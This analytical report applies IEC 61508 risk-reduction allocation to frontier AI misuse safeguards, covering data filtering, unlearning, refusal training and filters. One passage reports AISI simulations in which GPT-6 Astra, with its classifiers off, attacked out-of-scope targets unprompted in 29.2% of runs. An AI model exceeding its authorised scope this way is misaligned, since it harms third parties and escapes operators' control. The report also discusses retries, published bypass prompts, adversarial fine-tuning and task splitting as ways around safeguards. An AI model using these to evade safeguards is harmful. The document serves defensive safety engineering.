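A general-purpose model is the equipment under control if engineers treat its capabilities as the source of danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes roughly this approach to weapons of mass destruction. It traces a model's dangerous knowledge to its training data, which is too large for developers to remove every relevant text from, and treats later training as risk reduction. The model is the control system if it runs something else, as when an AI agent administers a company's computers. The computers are then the equipment under control. A model acts as a protective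 system when it refuses a dangerous request.

| Role of the model | Equipment under control | What refusals count as | Where to measure the risk without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The model | Part of its design | The released model without filters |
| Control system | Whatever the model operates | Part of ordinary control | The released model without filters |
| Protective system, when it refuses | The model's ability to answer | A safety function | A version trained to answer everything |

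Whether refusals count as part of the model's design or as a safety function changes the total risk reduction needed, but it should not change how much the system-level safeguards must supply. As an illustration, suppose a version that answers everything would give 1,000 harmful answers a year, the released model gives 100, and the target is one. If refusals are part of the design, the total reduction needed is a factor of 100, and the safeguards must supply all of it. If refusals are a safety function, the total is a factor of 1,000, of which refusals supply 10 and the safeguards must still supply 100. Starting from the released model and then crediting its refusals counts them twice. The safeguards would then seem to need only a factor of 10, and ten harmful answers a year would get through.

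IEC 61508 requires the control system to be separate from the measures that protect against its failures. A model's refusals and its harmful answers come from the same weights, and a prompt that gets the model to misbehave may also stop it from refusing. So if the model is the control system, it is hard to justify counting its refusals as a separate protective system.

The boundaries are harder to draw in products that combine parts from several companies. Ziosi and colleagues found little practical guidance for such products, and no standard way to list their dependencies or say who is responsible where the parts meet.

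### Tolerable frequencies and their substitutes

Other industries have published figures for tolerable risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million, as Ziosi and colleagues report.

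Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend the same kind of figure for AI, a probability multiplied by a severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they recommend limiting the probability of a specific scenario instead, for example a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the figure through a democratically legitimate process. In February 2025 they reported that no AI developer had explicitly stated one.

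When tolerable risk is defined as the total that society will accept from AI systems, someone has to divide the tolerable frequency of catastrophes among developers before any developer can divide risk reduction among its own safety measures. If ten developers each allow themselves one catastrophe per century, society should expect one per decade. A plant owner doesn't face this problem.

Campos and colleagues also describe how a developer translates the tolerance into a threshold for a measurable sign of danger, such as the model's score on a hacking test, and a threshold for a measurable sign of protection, such as how well the filters perform. The tolerance and the level of danger together determine the minimum level of protection, so a developer can't calculate that minimum without a stated tolerance.

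In place of a tolerable frequency, developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the thresholds for cyberattacks:

| Developer and policy | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
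| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None |

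OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the result, so a model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. None of these thresholds includes a frequency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, on the grounds that its thresholds only imply one and that it left terms such as "severe harm" undefined.

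An allocation needs both a severity of harm and a tolerable frequency. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act specify only the severity. They define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

Many developers estimate *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some comparison case. A similar principle in European transport requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use different comparisons, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If, for example, each model is allowed to add 10% to the risk of its predecessor, the risk can reach 2.6 times its original level after ten models, even though each increase is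 small. An allocation can use marginal risk if the comparison case stays the same and someone limits the total increase.

Human extinction is a further difficulty because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, its severity would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. No finite amount of risk reduction would then be enough. They see a solution in the ALARP principle, under which the owner of a risk keeps reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This can justify a decision to deploy a model, but it doesn't give a total amount of risk reduction to divide among the model, system-level safeguards and external measures.

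### Estimating the risk without safeguards

Researchers have made more progress on the other frequency, at least for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much AI increases the annual damage from nine kinds of attack. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the six-step method in general form.

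First, they combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Second, they broke each scenario into four factors:

$$\text{annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

An attacker has to complete every stage of an attack, such as entering a network, moving through it and encrypting files. The probability of success is therefore the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given that the previous one succeeded.

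Third, the researchers estimated the factors for a world without useful AI, using reports from security companies, law enforcement and the press. Fourth, they chose two benchmarks to indicate AI capability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards.

The fifth step connected the benchmarks to the factors. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert gave 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then discussed them with the others and revised them. For the remaining scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with different professional backgrounds. In the last step,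 a computer repeatedly drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplied the values together, which gave a distribution of annual damage.

A small example shows what the factors do. The numbers are illustrative.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
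| Annual damage | $20 million | $54 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but together they make the damage 2.7 times as high. AI adds $34 million a year in damage. If the tolerable addition were $3.4 million, the necessary risk reduction would be a factor of 10.

With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, so a measure that acts on only one factor, such as limiting how many people have access, would address only part of the added risk.

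An engineer allocating safety requirements needs an estimate of the risk without safeguards on the AI. The risk model provides one because it assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. However, its estimates of attackers' success already reflect the victims' defences, since they come largely from past attacks on networks that had firewalls and security staff. An allocation that started from these estimates could not count those defences again as risk reduction.

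The uncertainty is large enough to change the result. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts estimated much larger increases than the simulated experts, in some cases by more than a factor of ten, the width of a SIL band. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They note that attackers publish little about themselves, that what they do publish is mostly about successful attacks, and that criminals change their methods. The results have also aged, since AI had solved about 93% of Cybench by July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, although BountyBench remained far from solved.

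Anterola and colleagues came closer to calculating a necessary risk reduction. They began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, divided this among types of attacker, and estimated how much a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add. Then they asked how far a developer would have to reduce attackers' access to keep the added damage below a limit. To stay under $1 billion a year, effective exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of what it would be if anyone could use the model through a public interface. For a limit of $500 million the figure is 0.74%. In the terms of IEC 61508, these are risk reduction factors of

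$$\frac{1}{0.015} \approx 67 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{0.0074} \approx 135$$

These factors are modest by the standards of process plants, but they are sensitive to uncertain inputs. The estimate of $500 billion has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and across that range the first factor varies from about 13 to 133. The other inputs are the researchers' own judgements. Their limit of $1 billion comes from SB-53, where it applies to a single incident, whereas their damage figure is an annual total. They also measure exposure relative to public access, which may already include some safeguards, and note that open weights can raise exposure further because people who download the model can remove its safeguards. The factors therefore don't start from an unprotected model, whereas an allocation under IEC 61508 would.

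Anterola and colleagues ultimately base their proposed threshold on a test of model capability rather than on the damage calculation. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. A single successful trial is enough to meet this test. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten trials and Mythos Preview in six of ten, whereas no model from before 2026 had completed it.

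For biological weapons, the same researchers found too little evidence to propose a number. Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, is even further from having one. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores 13 models by multiplying several factors. In simulations, the score had a correlation of 0.57 with risky outcomes, which makes it useful for comparing models. But it measures how close a model is to dangerous conditions, not how often incidents occur, so it can't be compared with a tolerable frequency.

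### Safety integrity levels for AI

Feakins and colleagues suggest that frontier AI could benefit from an equivalent of SILs. They see possible forerunners in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards but have no industry standard behind them. They also acknowledge "long-standing reservations about SILs" among safety engineers.

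A model's capability level resembles a safety integrity level (SIL) less closely than it seems. The capability level describes the hazard, much as the pressure and contents of a vessel do, while a SIL is assigned to a safety function and depends on what other measures are in place. A very capable model might need only a modest filter if few people can use it, but the same filter might be inadequate for a public release.

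Khlaaf's more basic objection to borrowing reliability methods from hardware is that they assume random failures, whereas software fails systematically. She considers these methods even less suitable for machine learning models, which are larger, more complex and less predictable.

Defenders of SILs can answer that IEC 61508 allows for systematic failures by prescribing careful work instead of a calculated failure rate. But this requires agreement on which work is careful enough. Standards specify this for cars and aircraft software. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough. A SIL for an AI product would therefore lack the established practice that gives SILs their meaning in other industries.

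*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the 80% to 99% accuracy of typical AI models with SIL 4, which allows a railway function fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. As an illustration, suppose a camera system decides once a second whether there is an obstacle on the track. If it is right 99% of the time, it makes 36 mistakes an hour. Not every mistake is dangerous, and several cameras or repeated images would help, but that rate is about nine orders of magnitude above the SIL 4 limit.

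### Constant demands and repeated attempts

People make a similar mistake when they use the wrong SIL table to interpret a filter's miss rate. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests. That is a risk reduction factor of 20, which falls within SIL 1 in the low demand table. But that table is for functions that have to act no more than about once a year. A filter on a popular model checks every request, and harmful ones can arrive every minute, so the table doesn't apply.

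If 1,000 harmful requests arrive each day (again an illustrative number), the filter misses 50 a day, or about two an hour. In the table for frequent demands, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. To meet that, the filter could miss only

$$\frac{0.00001}{1{,}000/24} \approx 0.00000024$$

of harmful requests, or about one in four million. Even this would not amount to SIL 1 without the required rigour in development. Nor does a fixed hourly rate suit a filter very well, because the rate doubles when the number of harmful requests doubles, although nothing about the filter has changed. For an allocation it is better to state the failure fraction and the expected number of demands separately, and leave the SIL out.

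The low demand table could still suit a few measures, such as an emergency procedure for shutting down a compromised service, if operators expect to need each one less than once a year.

The second difference from a process plant is that people retry. Pressure in a vessel doesn't rise again in a slightly different way because the relief valve worked the first time, but an attacker can rephrase a request. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is

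$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. After 90 attempts it is 99%. To keep the chance at 5% over twenty attempts, the safeguards could let through only about 0.26% of individual attempts, one in 390.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so assuming independence can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose that the safeguards have one weakness and that 5% of attackers know about it. Those attackers succeed on the first attempt and the others fail all twenty times, so an attacker's overall chance of success remains 5%. If somebody publishes the weakness, nearly everyone can succeed. Attackers may also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first.

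A developer can avoid part of this problem by counting a whole campaign by one attacker as a single demand, so that the failure fraction is the share of campaigns that succeed. But the definition of a campaign has to include the attacker's effort, because a failure fraction measured against an afternoon's work is a poor guide to how often an attacker with a month and a large budget would succeed. In the simulated network attack, success increased steadily with the amount of computing the AI could use, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and showed no sign of levelling off.

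### Whether an attacker can have a probability

Some of these difficulties lead to the more general objection that there is no probability to allocate for deliberate attacks. A relief valve fails at much the same rate whether or not engineers install a shutdown system beside it, but an attacker looks for the weakest measure and changes plans when the defences change. The safeguards also affect how attractive the target is, and so how many attacks are attempted. Past attack frequencies may therefore be a poor guide to future ones once a developer has changed the safeguards in response.

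Khlaaf distinguishes between safety, which protects the surroundings from a system, and security, which protects a system from hostile surroundings. Misuse of AI involves both, because an attacker must first defeat the safeguards (a security problem) and can then use the model to harm other people (a safety problem). Safety engineers have a long history of failure rates to draw on, but security engineers have no comparable records for attackers who adapt.

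One reply is that allocation doesn't require precise probabilities. IEC 61508 lets engineers determine the necessary risk reduction qualitatively, for example with the risk graph in Part 5. They choose a category for how severe the consequences would be, how often people are exposed, whether people could avoid the danger and how likely the event is, and the combination leads to a SIL. Governments already rate deliberate attacks in a similar way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the UK's National Risk Register, which rates cyberattacks and pandemics on the same scales of likelihood and impact. Even Khlaaf, who objects to failure rates, uses broad bands of likelihood in an example about biased language models.

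This reply addresses false precision but only partly answers the original objection. Someone still has to judge whether attacks are "likely" or "unlikely", and an attacker can invalidate that judgement as easily as a numerical estimate. A risk graph also has to reflect a tolerable risk, because otherwise nothing connects its categories to a particular SIL. A risk graph for AI would therefore still depend on the missing tolerable frequency, but fewer people would notice the gap because it would be in the graph's design.

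Another option is to set requirements that don't depend on a probability. Touzet and colleagues studied five sectors, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that each combines estimates of probability with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They want the same for AI. However, engineers can't give fixed guarantees without knowing how a system works inside, and current models are too opaque for that. The researchers therefore call for work on AI systems whose safety people can verify.

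A developer can also make the probability conditional on an attack. Testers can measure how often the safeguards fail against a team with specified skills, tools and time, though it may be impossible to say how many skilled groups will attack the model next year. The developer can then repeat the allocation for ten such attacks a year and for a thousand to see whether the same measures suffice.

IEC 61508 doesn't help specify that team. It requires the hazard and risk analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, but its allocation clause has no separate rule for an opponent who studies the safeguards. The failure targets in the SIL tables don't distinguish a demand caused by a stuck valve from one that somebody designed to get past the safeguards.

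## How much risk reduction can be credited to training

A developer can make a model safer through training in two ways. It can try to keep the model from having a dangerous ability, by leaving the relevant texts out of the training data or by erasing what the model learned from them. Or it can leave the ability in place and train the model not to use it, by teaching it to refuse certain requests or, if it works as an agent, to stay within the scope its user has authorised.

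*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing an ability from a model and suppressing it. An allocation has to keep the two apart because an attacker can bring back a suppressed ability but would have to teach the model a removed one again. It is often unclear which of the two a developer has achieved.

### How removal and suppression work

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In *data filtering*, the developer scores the documents for dangerous content and deletes the worst before pretraining starts. This works only if the developer finds nearly all the documents that teach a dangerous ability. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a model may also infer harmful information from harmless texts, and that if the model still has the ability after pretraining,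 the developer has to pay for another training run.

In *unlearning*, the developer collects examples of what a finished model should forget and what it should keep, then trains the model further. In a common method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), this training pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted texts towards a random direction and keeps its activity on the other texts steady. The developer doesn't need to find every relevant document, but several research groups have found that the supposedly forgotten knowledge can re-emerge.

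*Refusal training* suppresses behaviour by showing the model harmful requests paired with refusals. The developer usually adds reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the training generalises poorly, the model may refuse harmless requests that resemble the examples and comply with harmful ones that don't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes the result as a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact.

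A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is therefore weak evidence of a lasting reduction, since the ability may have been suppressed rather than removed. Trying to restore the ability gives better evidence. Testers can retrain the model on the missing subject (*adversarial fine-tuning*) and record how much training it takes to bring the ability back. They can retrain it on something unrelated, as ordinary customers do, and check whether the protection survives. They can also give the model the missing information and check whether it uses it.

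### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran all these tests on models they had trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training data. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and used relatively harmless facts about topics such as virology as a stand-in for that knowledge.

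Their filter passed any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, about 91% of the total, and a small classifier then checked the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword list had caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in the last. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

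The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard set, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and prepared another version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

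For the attack, they fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, whereas earlier protections added after pretraining had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

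However, the filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defence the researchers tried. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could find them too, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for facts than for help with interpreting and combining them.

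Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, a developer cannot make a model stay within its authorised scope by filtering its training data.

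### Later results on filtering and unlearning

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared RMU with filtering out individual tokens and with filtering out whole documents, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the ability after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Both ratios grew with model size.

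Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They tried to suppress medicine while preserving the neighbouring subject of biology. They first deleted the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

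| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

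At the largest size, the attack took 20 times as long against suppression during pretraining as against filtering alone. Suppression had little effect on general text, though it made the model somewhat worse at biology. The trend with size is encouraging, but Glarou and Jaggi trained the largest model on roughly 20 billion tokens, and the attacker needed only about 0.01% as many to undo the protection.

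The filtered models in this experiment recovered after 0.1 million tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* were still resistant after 305 million. This is probably because the tests differ. Predicting medical prose as well as an unfiltered model does is much easier than answering specialist questions without seeing the options, and medicine is a broad subject that overlaps with much of the text left after filtering. A developer who quotes a figure for resistance therefore needs to say what counted as recovery.

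Such a figure is also not a risk reduction factor, because it measures the resources an attacker needs, not the share of attackers who fail. The 305-million-token attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the main obstacle, since it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time. If that stopped four groups in five (an illustrative number), the factor would be 5. If one group then published its retrained model, the factor for everyone else would fall to 1.

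Fine-tuning results also matter for hosted models, even though users normally can't change the weights. If testers can't restore an ability by retraining the model, a cleverly worded prompt is unlikely to restore it. Failure to restore it by retraining is the best available evidence that the ability is absent rather than hidden, although a better attack might still succeed.

### The case for putting the largest share in training

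Safety engineers have long preferred removing hazards to guarding against them. ISO/IEC Guide 51 likewise puts inherently safe design first, guards second and information for users last. If a chemical process can't reach a dangerous pressure, the owner doesn't depend on a relief valve or on anybody reading a warning sign. Similarly, if a model lacks the information needed to produce a dangerous recipe, safety doesn't depend on a filter catching every request for it. Training also protects every product built on the model, including those whose deployers install no safeguards, and it is the only measure the developer can still rely on after releasing the weights.

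The Guide 51 order supports data filtering much better than it supports refusal training. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to is still hazardous, like a machine with a built-in guard. Refusals therefore belong in the middle of the order, along with output filters, even though developers train refusals into the model.

Guide 51 also sets the order in which designers should consider measures, but it does not specify what share of the risk reduction each must provide. A designer who has removed as much of the hazard as possible may still need guards for most of the reduction. The functional safety standards offer little help in calculating these shares. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) places functional safety among the guards and offers no method for AI used in inherently safe design or in information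 for users.

### The argument that safety is not a model property

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse must be primarily outside the model. They limit the claim mainly to misuse and consider it weaker for accidents and other failures. Their argument has four steps, and each is open to a different reply.

The argument starts from the observation that the harm in an output usually depends on what somebody does with it. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link, just as a real colleague's email might. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whoever asks for them. Siddiqui and colleagues would add detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal. Narayanan and Kapoor were more sceptical about an exception for biology. They held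 that information on creating pathogens was already online, that the laboratory work was the hard part, and that most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology. Both sides therefore accept some exceptions but disagree about how many hazardous events qualify.

They then argue that the model lacks the context to judge whether a request is harmful. The malicious part of a phishing attack is the page behind the link, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. The argument is hard to dispute for short requests, but less convincing for an agent that carries out a whole cyberattack, because the agent has to see the target's network and the result of each step. Attackers can still divide the work among several sessions so that the purpose isn't clear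 from any one of them.

They conclude that a model can prevent such misuse only by refusing the whole category, meaning all emails or all bioengineering. But an allocation doesn't require any single measure to prevent misuse completely. Refusals that stop people who state their purpose openly still reduce the risk somewhat. The reduction may be small, because rewording a request takes almost no effort, and a developer shouldn't claim a larger one unless its testers also hid their purpose.

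The last step in the argument is that refusing a whole category of requests blocks too many legitimate uses. This is clearly true of email but less true elsewhere, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it a worthwhile trade when developers refuse to generate any nude images. Data filtering involves a similar trade, since a model that never learned virology doesn't have to judge context to withhold it, but also can't help a vaccine researcher. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that operators of hosted models could partly remedy this by giving trusted users access to a database of the missing material, because filtered models can still use information given to them in the prompt.

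*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts several of these points but rejects blanket conclusions. It argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes careful judgement in each case. The original essay doesn't call training useless either. It implies that the credit an allocation gives to training has to vary with the hazardous event, and should be close to zero for phishing emails.

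### GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about hidden purposes doesn't apply when nobody asked for the harm. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (its filters against dangerous hacking) switched off. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software or services that other organisations depend on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had requested the attacks and the targets were outside the authorised scope, but everything took place in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed a supply-chain attack in 6.3% of runs.

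Switching off the classifiers is what makes this result useful for an allocation, because it rules out counting the filters' protection twice.

The credit for training is the rate at which a version without the safety training would do harm, divided by the rate at which the trained version does. AISI's figures supply only the second rate. But no version can attack in more than 100% of runs, so the credit for this event, in this simulation, has an upper limit:

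$$\text{Astra: } \frac{1}{0.292} \approx 3.4 \qquad\qquad \text{Sol: } \frac{1}{0.063} \approx 16$$

The true factors are lower if an untrained version would sometimes leave the targets alone or fail to break in. Sol's figure may be lower than the other model's because it attempted fewer attacks, or because it attempted as many and failed more often. In the second case, the difference reflects weaker hacking skills rather than better training, and the protection would disappear as models improve. Deliberately removing the skill is unattractive because a company that uses an agent to find flaws in its own network wants the same skill.

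Risk reduction credited to one model's training can be wrong for the next model. An operator who measured Sol and assumed Astra would behave the same way would have underestimated Astra's rate in the simulation by a factor of 4.6. Results from this single simulation don't give a rate for ordinary use, where an agent may seldom be in a position to attack anyone.

### The limit on claims for a control system

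When an agent administers a company's computers, the model is the ordinary control system. IEC 61508 therefore doesn't allow a claimed rate below 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour unless the owner designates the model as safety-related.

Whether this limit matters depends on how often the agent has the opportunity to do harm. If it attacked on 29.2% of opportunities, as Astra did in the simulation, it would reach the limit with one opportunity every

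$$\frac{0.292}{0.00001} = 29{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

or about 3.3 years of running time. With more frequent opportunities, its failure rate is above the limit anyway and the owner simply has to claim the higher rate. With rarer ones, the limit prevents the owner from claiming the full benefit. Scale makes this restriction more important. If 1,000 such agents run continuously (an illustrative number), even the lowest permitted claim adds up to about 88 dangerous failures a year, which other measures must deal with.

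The conditions attached to the claim are harder to satisfy than the limit. The owner needs evidence for the claimed rate, such as operating experience. But developers replace their models every few months, and the jump from Sol to Astra suggests that experience with one model is weak evidence about the next. IEC also requires the owner to determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes. The model's refusals can't count as a separate protective measure, since they depend on the model's own weights.

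An owner who can't meet the conditions has to designate the model as safety-related and build it to the corresponding SIL. Owners can't currently do this for a frontier model because of how the standards classify AI.

### The three technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI technology by how far engineers can show that it has the properties a safety function needs.

| Class | Meaning | Coverage in the 2025 draft of IEC 61508-1 |
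|---|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards | Covered |
| II | Existing standards aren't sufficient, but engineers can identify further methods that give the necessary risk reduction | Covered, together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | Engineers can't identify methods that would be sufficient | Not covered; a note allows SILs for the hardware that runs it |

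The class depends on the available methods as well as the technology, so it can change as research progresses. The last column comes from the draft that IEC circulated in February 2025 and marked as subject to change, so the final wording could differ.

If a frontier model's refusals are to serve as a safety function, the model fits class III best. ISO/IEC lists several obstacles to verifying AI, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour. All of them are severe in a model that accepts any text. To argue for class II, a developer would have to show that methods such as adversarial testing and staged release establish a particular failure fraction, and a test that fails to find a way past the refusals doesn't do that. A classifier with a single narrow task has a better chance of reaching class II.

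TR 5469 also classifies systems by how they use AI. In usage level A1, the AI is part of the safety system and can make decisions automatically. Refusals fit this level if they count as a safety function. In usage level C, the AI is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. Training fits this level if it only reduces the number of harmful answers that reach the output filter. Level C includes techniques that reduce risk further but whose failure wouldn't make the risk unacceptable. On a strict reading, the allocation would therefore have to reach its target without them, and training used at this level would get no credit.

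### What an allocation could enter

Giving training no credit is too strict for a practical allocation, since testers can measure that it reduces harmful answers. A reasonable convention would be to credit refusals and scope training with a risk reduction factor of at most 10. SIL 1 begins just above 10 in the low demand table, so a developer who stays within that limit isn't claiming a SIL for technology that can't yet have one. The table wasn't designed for functions that act all day, but its boundary is still a useful limit. The developer would also need measurements made with the filters off by testers who adapt their attacks, and would have to repeat them for every new model. For unrequested attacks like those in AISI's simulation, Astra's credit couldn't exceed 3.4.

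Data filtering needs a different entry because it changes the hazard itself, lowering the estimated harm before any safety function acts. The size of the reduction depends on how many people could supply the missing information themselves.

| Hazardous event | Can the model recognise it? | Can training remove the ability at a reasonable cost? | Credit for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workable instructions for a biological weapon | Often, unless the user splits up the questions | Partly, at some cost to researchers | A lower starting risk from filtering, and up to 10 for refusals |
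| A phishing email | Rarely | No, since it takes ordinary writing skill | None |
| An agent attacks systems outside its scope | Yes, if the scope is clear | No, since defenders need the same skill | The measured factor, up to 10 |

Suppose that an unfiltered model trained to answer everything would give 500 useful answers a year to people planning a biological attack, and that the tolerable number is one. These numbers are illustrative. Data filtering reduces the 500 to 200, because the remaining users supply scientific papers themselves or ask about subjects that the filter left in. Refusal training reduces the 200 to 20. The developer has to measure this second step on the filtered model, since the people who still get useful answers from it are likely to be more skilled than average and may also be better at getting around refusals. Other measures then have to supply a factor of

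$$\frac{500}{2.5 \times 10} = 20$$

If somebody publishes a prompt that defeats the refusals, the factor of 10 is lost immediately and the other measures need to supply a factor of 200. The factor of 2.5 from data filtering is smaller, but the prompt doesn't affect it.

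## What filters and deployment controls can carry

The developer in the last example still needed a factor of 20 from other measures, or 200 once somebody published a prompt that defeats the model's refusals. In a hosted service, the operator can supply part of this with filters, which check text entering and leaving the model, and deployment controls, which limit who uses the model and what the model can reach. Neither requires changing the weights, so an operator can tighten them or switch them off much faster than a developer can retrain a model.

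### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a customer who is planning a biological attack asks a hosted model for help. The operator has already approved this person's account. An input filter checks the request and may block it. If it doesn't, the model answers or refuses, and an output filter checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it. The operator stores the exchange. Later, an automated monitor or an employee may review it, and the operator may suspend the account.

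| Step | What counts as a failure | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Someone the operator meant to exclude gets an account | The operator, by sending in fake applicants |
| Input filter | A harmful request reaches the model | The operator |
| Model | The model helps instead of refusing | Anyone who can run it with the filters off |
| Output filter | A harmful answer reaches the customer | The operator; outside testers can measure only the combined result |
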